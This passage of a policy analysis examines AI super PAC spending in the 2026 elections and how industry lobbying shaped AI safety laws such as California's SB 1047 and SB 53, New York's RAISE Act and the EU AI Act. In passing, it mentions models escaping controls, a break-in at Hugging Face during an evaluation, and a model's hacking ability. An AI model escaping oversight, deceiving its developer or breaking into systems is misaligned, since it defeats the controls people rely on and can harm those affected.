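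The race also exposed a weakness in the strategy borrowed from Fairshake. Legislators have less reason to fear an $8 million attack if another group will spend $15 million defending them. Fairshake had no comparable opponent in 2024, but the AI industry was divided, so Bores had a group spending on his side. Public First can't protect every candidate, though, and some might still prefer a quiet race to an expensive one.

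Some candidates took Leading the Future's spending as a reason to campaign against AI super PACs, though the group presumably meant it to discourage support for AI regulation. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, made a point of attacking these super PACs. He won a state Senate race the same month Bores lost.

### Why the success rates say little

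In the first count after the November election, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future (85%) had won, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First (59%). Two of Leading the Future's races still had no declared winner.

A network can have a high success rate without changing any election result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 25% chance. On average, about 41 of the 48 will win even if its money makes no difference.

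Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge compared FEC records with independent ratings of each race and found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He published his count five days before the vote, so later spending could have changed that share. The share also depends on which races the raters considered contested.

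White, in *Election results*, classes a race as competitive if the raters call it a toss-up or see it leaning to one party. Another problem with success rates is that counting seats gives a cheap, easy win the same weight as an expensive defeat. In White's election-night figures for the primaries, which combine cryptocurrency and AI money, the spenders got the result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats, or 91%, but only 72% of the money went to the winning side.

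Most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in riskier races lost. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican senator for South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". The Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina each received more than $500,000 in support and lost, but Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat in Florida, kept his seat.

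These defeats are weak evidence that AI money is useless or that voters punished the candidates it backed. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were also angry about prices and the war in Iran. Republicans backed by Public First lost as well, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. AI may still have mattered, since two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that it would do society more harm than good, but voters who dislike AI can still choose a senator for other reasons.

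The primaries should be a better test of the money's effect, because fewer people vote in them and candidates are less well known. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on them, partly because it believed it could make candidates' names familiar and shape their views on AI. It claimed several early victories in Texas, Illinois and North Carolina, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. But some of the winners it supported already had other strong backers, such as President Trump.

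Its advertisements also weren't always about AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that cost about $372,000 to air and presented the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" without explicitly mentioning AI. Gober won his nomination, but his voters can't have been endorsing an AI policy that the advertisement left out.

### Whether the money changes legislators' votes

Winning candidates don't always take the positions their funders want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the election for governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among its main beneficiaries in Congress, has called for federal safeguards. Jimmy Panetta of California, another Democrat it backed, is closer to the network's position.

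Panetta's agreement doesn't show that money influenced him. Political groups look for candidates who already share their views, so legislators who receive AI money would probably vote differently from others even if the money had no influence. To separate selection from influence, a researcher could first compare districts where a backed candidate narrowly won a primary with districts where one narrowly lost, which would show what a network gains by helping someone into office. To test whether spending changes legislators' positions, the researcher would need to know their positions before they received support or saw a colleague attacked, and how they voted afterward.

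Blocking a law in Congress is much easier than passing one, so the networks may not need many votes. Both houses have to agree, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 members to get past a determined minority. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded supporters of AI regulation of the 60-vote requirement. But the same rule makes it hard for his network to get the national law it wants in place of state ones.

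Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than AI money. Some donors seem to have reached a similar conclusion. Ron Conway distanced himself from Leading the Future in October and said he wouldn't give again. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election and plans to spend again in 2028. The new Congress takes office in January 2027, and its first votes on AI will let researchers compare members who received the networks' support with similar members who didn't.

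## Legislative histories of AI safety bills

Companies often write to legislators to say what they want changed in a bill, which records of lobbying spending seldom show. Each version of a bill is public, so researchers can check which of the requested changes were made. They can't easily tell whether a letter caused a change, because several people usually object to the same requirement, the legislator may have planned to drop it anyway, and much of the lobbying happens in private meetings.

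### The early objections to California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent catastrophes involving the most advanced AI models. An early version would have required a developer to determine that a model was safe before starting to train it, which was impractical because a model can't be tested before it exists. In May, industry groups opposed the bill in a letter published by SIIA (2024), a software trade association, arguing that the federal government was already dealing with the issue.

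By the summer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill instead required developers to set up safety procedures before training a model and assess its risks afterwards. Outside auditors would check their work, and a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would oversee them. The bill covered only models that took at least $100 million worth of computing power to train, and the committee knew of no such model at the time.

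Meta complained in June that the bill would force companies to meet "standards that don't exist" and put unrealistic obligations on developers of open models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google also sent Wiener a letter of concern, ThePrint reported. But Meta, Google and Microsoft wrote little about the bill's protection for whistleblowers, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). It is unclear from their letters whether they had no objection to it or did not want to oppose it in public.

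### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

In a letter to the Assembly on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote that it didn't support the bill but would if legislators made a long list of changes. It wanted the law to require companies to publish a safety plan and be honest about it, but let them decide what it contained. The state would mostly step in after a catastrophe, when a court would consider the plan's quality in deciding whether the company was liable.

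Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. Its own leaders had spent months writing a safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A state agency that had never built such a model, it argued, could easily write the wrong practices into law. The objection is serious, but Anthropic's alternative relies on liability, which is a weak deterrent against a catastrophe that no company could pay for.

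Wiener amended SB 1047 in August 2024. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original bill and the version Anthropic had proposed. Several of the changes that Anthropic requested but did not get match SB 53, the law that California passed a year later.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 in September 2025 |
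|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but another state agency took over some of its powers | No new regulator |
| Let the state act before any harm only in a few cases | Partly adopted, though the attorney general could still seek court orders | Fines for not publishing a framework, not following it or not reporting an incident |
| Make the quality of the safety plan count in court after a catastrophe | Adopted | No such clause |
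| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Not adopted | No such checks |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | Not adopted | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Not adopted | Contractors left out |

The August amendments also replaced the July text's requirement for tests that gave "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe with a requirement that developers take "reasonable care" to avoid harm. Courts use reasonable care in ordinary accident cases, so a developer who took sensible precautions would have been safer from penalties even if those precautions failed.

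Wiener said he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and believed he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. Researchers rarely find such direct evidence that a letter influenced a bill. But a senator looking for votes also has a reason to appear accommodating, and Wiener had already changed the bill for developers of open models.

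### OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about the same text

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill on the same day Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic added that it wasn't certain, and it did not ask Newsom to sign. The two companies sold similar products and would have had similar duties under the bill, so the cost of complying can't fully explain why they disagreed.

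OpenAI argued that only the federal government should regulate frontier models. It wrote that chemical and biological weapons are matters of national security, and that states hiring their own experts would compete with federal agencies for the few people who understand the subject. It also warned that companies might leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing the safety plans but didn't claim that the plans would be useless or too expensive.

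OpenAI named three federal bills it supported instead. It described one as backing the government's AI Safety Institute, one as giving researchers access to computing power and one as paying for education in AI. All three might be useful, but as described, none would have required a developer to test a model or report an accident.

People outside the leading companies also opposed the bill. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported the aim of responsible development but feared that the bill would harm the open-source community. Critics cited in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* worried that liability would discourage companies such as Meta from releasing models openly, which would hurt the many start-ups that can't afford to train their own. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, also wrote to Wiener.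 In a second letter, to the speaker of the California Assembly, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the August amendments had improved the bill but still found substantial problems in its design.

OpenAI and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce both cited Lofgren's letter, which makes it hard to tell who influenced whom. A company may have helped persuade a member of Congress whose views it then quotes, or the member may have reached the same conclusion independently and given the company a better argument than its own.

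### The veto and its reasons

On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked Newsom to veto the bill. They objected to "unrealistic guarantees", liability regardless of fault, identity checks on cloud customers and compulsory shutdown switches. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) mainly criticised the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also thought the bill ignored how people would use a model, and so applied strict standards even to basic functions. OpenAI's argument about federal authority did not persuade him. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

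A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also focuses on the largest models. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold SB 1047 didn't have. So his main published reason for the veto applies at least as well to SB 53. He had also asked for rules based on evidence, and a report published in the meantime by experts he appointed may have reassured him. But the clearest difference between the two bills is that SB 53 demands less of developers.

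### How SB 53 became lighter

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, and publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

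Some of the smaller changes could matter a lot. The law does not protect contractors, so an outside tester who reports a danger has no claim under it. Developers also no longer have to publish risk assessments for models they use only internally, and instead send the state a confidential summary. But a model can be dangerous before its release, as OpenAI's escapes showed.

Legislators also narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Under the September text, a loss of control counts if it kills or injures somebody. An escape that hurts nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around the controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Behaviour that a test was designed to provoke doesn't count. A developer could therefore argue that it needn't report an incident like the break-in at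 Hugging Face, which happened during a cybersecurity evaluation.

Penalties fell much more between SB 1047 and SB 53 than between the two versions of SB 53. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty for a first violation of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $100 million for a billion-dollar training run. That penalty applied when a violation caused harm or an imminent danger, while SB 53's applies to failures such as not publishing a document. Even so, SB 53's $1 million penalty equals what Anthropic earned about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026.

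The committee doesn't record which company asked for which change. Anthropic was the only leading developer on its list of supporters, and no leading developer opposed the bill under its own name. Trade associations opposed it instead, which agrees with Tran and colleagues' finding that companies tend to leave the detailed argument to them. Attributing a change to "opposition" can also mislead, since Anthropic supported SB 53 but had asked Wiener in 2024 to remove contractors from the whistleblower rules of SB 1047.

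The California Chamber and two technology associations still wanted more changes after these concessions. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error, and they wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation. They also objected to the revenue limit, because a small company could build a dangerous model too. They had already made that argument about SB 1047, so it wasn't a new objection raised after legislators had met their other demands. The argument is consistent with real concern about danger, but also with a wish to put the same burden on smaller rivals.

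Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last major amendments. It told legislators that the law would formalise what it and many other leading developers already did, and would remove the temptation to cut back safety work to compete. That is a good reason for a law, but a year earlier Anthropic had written that transparency alone would let companies adopt very weak plans and face only public disapproval. It had wanted stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes, and the bill added none. Under the law, a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the law would not by itself have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge.

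### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It required developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, the same deadline that Anthropic had called too short in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing with the legislature on changes that cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million but kept the 72-hour deadline.

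The lower penalty for a first violation matches California's. It benefited both companies that wanted cheaper rules and companies that wanted the states' rules to agree, so the change is not evidence of which aim prevailed. The deadline survived, which is better evidence that a state can keep a stricter duty after hearing the industry's objections.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either law on outside checks by requiring annual audits. California's legislators had removed a similar duty from SB 53, though it wouldn't have started until 2030. OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 therefore can't have depended on the bill requiring less than SB 53. An audit could still be a small burden if the developer picks a lenient auditor.

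### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks. In 2022, as legislators debated adding some, OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses, according to a document Time published in 2023. The final Act does not treat every general-purpose model as high-risk, but it gives the developers of these models separate duties.

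France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with codes of conduct in late 2023, while the French company Mistral was lobbying for lighter treatment. They failed, and the Act that became law in 2024 requires developers to document their models. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report incidents. The industry did win an exemption from some of the paperwork for openly released models, unless they are among the most powerful.

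In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that describes one way to comply with these duties. Meta refused to sign it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does. Its refusal is therefore better evidence that it prefers to choose how it meets the legal duties than that it rejects them.

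That summer more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone major parts of the Act for two years, both for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses such as hiring. In 2026 the EU adopted a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that moved the duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery to August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates. The Commission said the technical standards for high-risk uses weren't ready. Meta had made a similar complaint about SB 1047. The complaint is fair, but a delay also benefits companies that would rather not have the rules at all.

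### Whether the companies changed or the laws did

Anthropic gave a cautious verdict on SB 1047 but fully supported SB 53, and the differences between the bills are enough to explain the shift. SB 53 left out most of what the company had objected to in SB 1047 and required little that it wasn't already doing. There is no evidence in its letters that it had changed its mind about the danger, which it had called real and serious from the start.

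Lighter laws can't explain OpenAI's change of position. On 9 September 2026 it endorsed four California bills. SB 813 and AB 1405 establish a framework for outside evaluation and audits of AI systems, and the other two deal with biological threats and with chatbots used by children. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* quotes OpenAI as saying it hadn't endorsed some of these bills before and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in its models' capabilities. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI had lobbied against some of them.

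OpenAI also called for mandatory national rules that day, including common testing standards, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and compulsory incident reports. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists evaluation before release. Much of this resembles SB 1047, but OpenAI had also asked for federal rules in its 2024 letter opposing that bill, so the two positions are compatible. The clearer change is that OpenAI now promised to support state laws until Congress acted, whereas in 2024 it had opposed a state bill on the grounds that Congress should act.

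A greater sense of danger could explain this, since the call came two months after the break-in at Hugging Face and about a week after OpenAI confirmed Astra's hacking ability. But national rules could also spare OpenAI from dealing with each state separately. OpenAI risked little by endorsing SB 813 and AB 1405, because Newsom signed both bills that same day. To judge how strongly OpenAI supports a rule, a researcher would need to see whether the company argues for a strict provision while legislators can still remove it.

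OpenAI proposed that the national rules cover only the few companies building the most powerful models and not restrict open models. This proposal doesn't fit well with the charge that incumbents want rules to burden smaller rivals.

| Bill or code | Duty at issue | Company positions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Safety plans, outside audits and liability for harm | OpenAI opposed it, Meta and Google raised concerns, and Anthropic thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Vetoed in 2024 |
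| SB 53, California | Independent audits from 2030 | Anthropic supported the final bill, and trade associations opposed it or wanted more changes | Signed in 2025 without the audits |
| RAISE Act, New York | Penalties of up to $30 million | Leading the Future attacked the sponsor and later endorsed the law | Signed in 2025 with a maximum of $3 million |
| SB 315, Illinois | Annual audits | OpenAI endorsed it | Audit duty in the bill |
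| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Framework for outside evaluation and audits | OpenAI endorsed both on the day of signing | Signed in 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Detailed steps for complying with the AI Act | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed in part and Meta refused | In use since 2025, with signing voluntary |

### The case for one national standard

Companies that want federal pre-emption argue that they can't reasonably follow fifty different sets of rules. At a debate in December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave the example of some online safety laws that make a service check its users' ages while limiting the personal information it may collect or keep to do so. He warned that small businesses would find such differences especially expensive and might withdraw from some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate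 Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

His argument is strongest where two laws conflict, since a company can't comply with both a law that requires a piece of data and one that forbids it. But frontier safety laws so far differ mainly in strictness. A developer that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day limit, as long as the two states require similar information. The extra cost then comes mostly from following the strictest state's law, which is a real burden but not one caused by conflicting laws.

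The CCIA's economist estimated in 2025 that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. So about 94% of the estimate depends on an assumption about economic growth, and very little of it measures the cost of complying with different laws. The economist also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but developers only have to follow the 131 that became law.

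Opponents of pre-emption reply that its supporters long offered no federal standard in exchange. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the first major attempt, a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, from a budget bill. Anthropic had made a similar argument for state action in 2024, when it told Newsom that Congress would probably not act in time. More than two years later, Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law, and the White House Accord of September 2026 was voluntary.

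### From the moratorium to a federal minimum

After the Senate vote, the campaign moved to the president. In December 2025, Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Alan Butler of the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued that a president has no power to cancel state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures was a statute.

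Lawsuits and federal pressure could still affect what states did. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before a court had ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department. In EPIC's view, the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, Doug Fiefia's bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent, but the White House then told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "unfixable", and the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The objection on record came from the government, so a study limited to company letters would miss it.

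In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill that combined pre-emption with federal duties. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Opponents could no longer say that nobody was offering a federal standard, so they objected to its terms. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court against other state laws. Fiefia later objected that three years "is a lifetime in AI".

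Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate the businesses that use AI. But SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 deal mostly with the three areas closed to states, so the federal duties would have to be strong to make up for the loss.

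Trahan published a different plan on 19 November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress. Under her "floor preemption", federal law would set a minimum, and states could keep more protective laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that she also wants more incident reporting, and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

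A federal minimum would address the fear that Congress will replace good state laws with a weak national one. It would do much less for companies that object to differences between states, because the strictest states could keep their own rules. Someone would also have to decide whether a law that requires faster reports but fewer audits is "more protective". A company that mainly wants uniform rules ought to accept a strict national standard that replaces state laws, so opposition to such a standard would suggest that the company mainly wants light rules.

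None of the three speakers at the December debate expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in Utah, where legislators are considering whether to make audits compulsory and how to stop companies from choosing and paying auditors who will go easy on them. Schruers wants lawmakers to first define what an audit would measure. His request is reasonable because auditors need a standard to work to. Legislators could write one and see how much the industry still objects.
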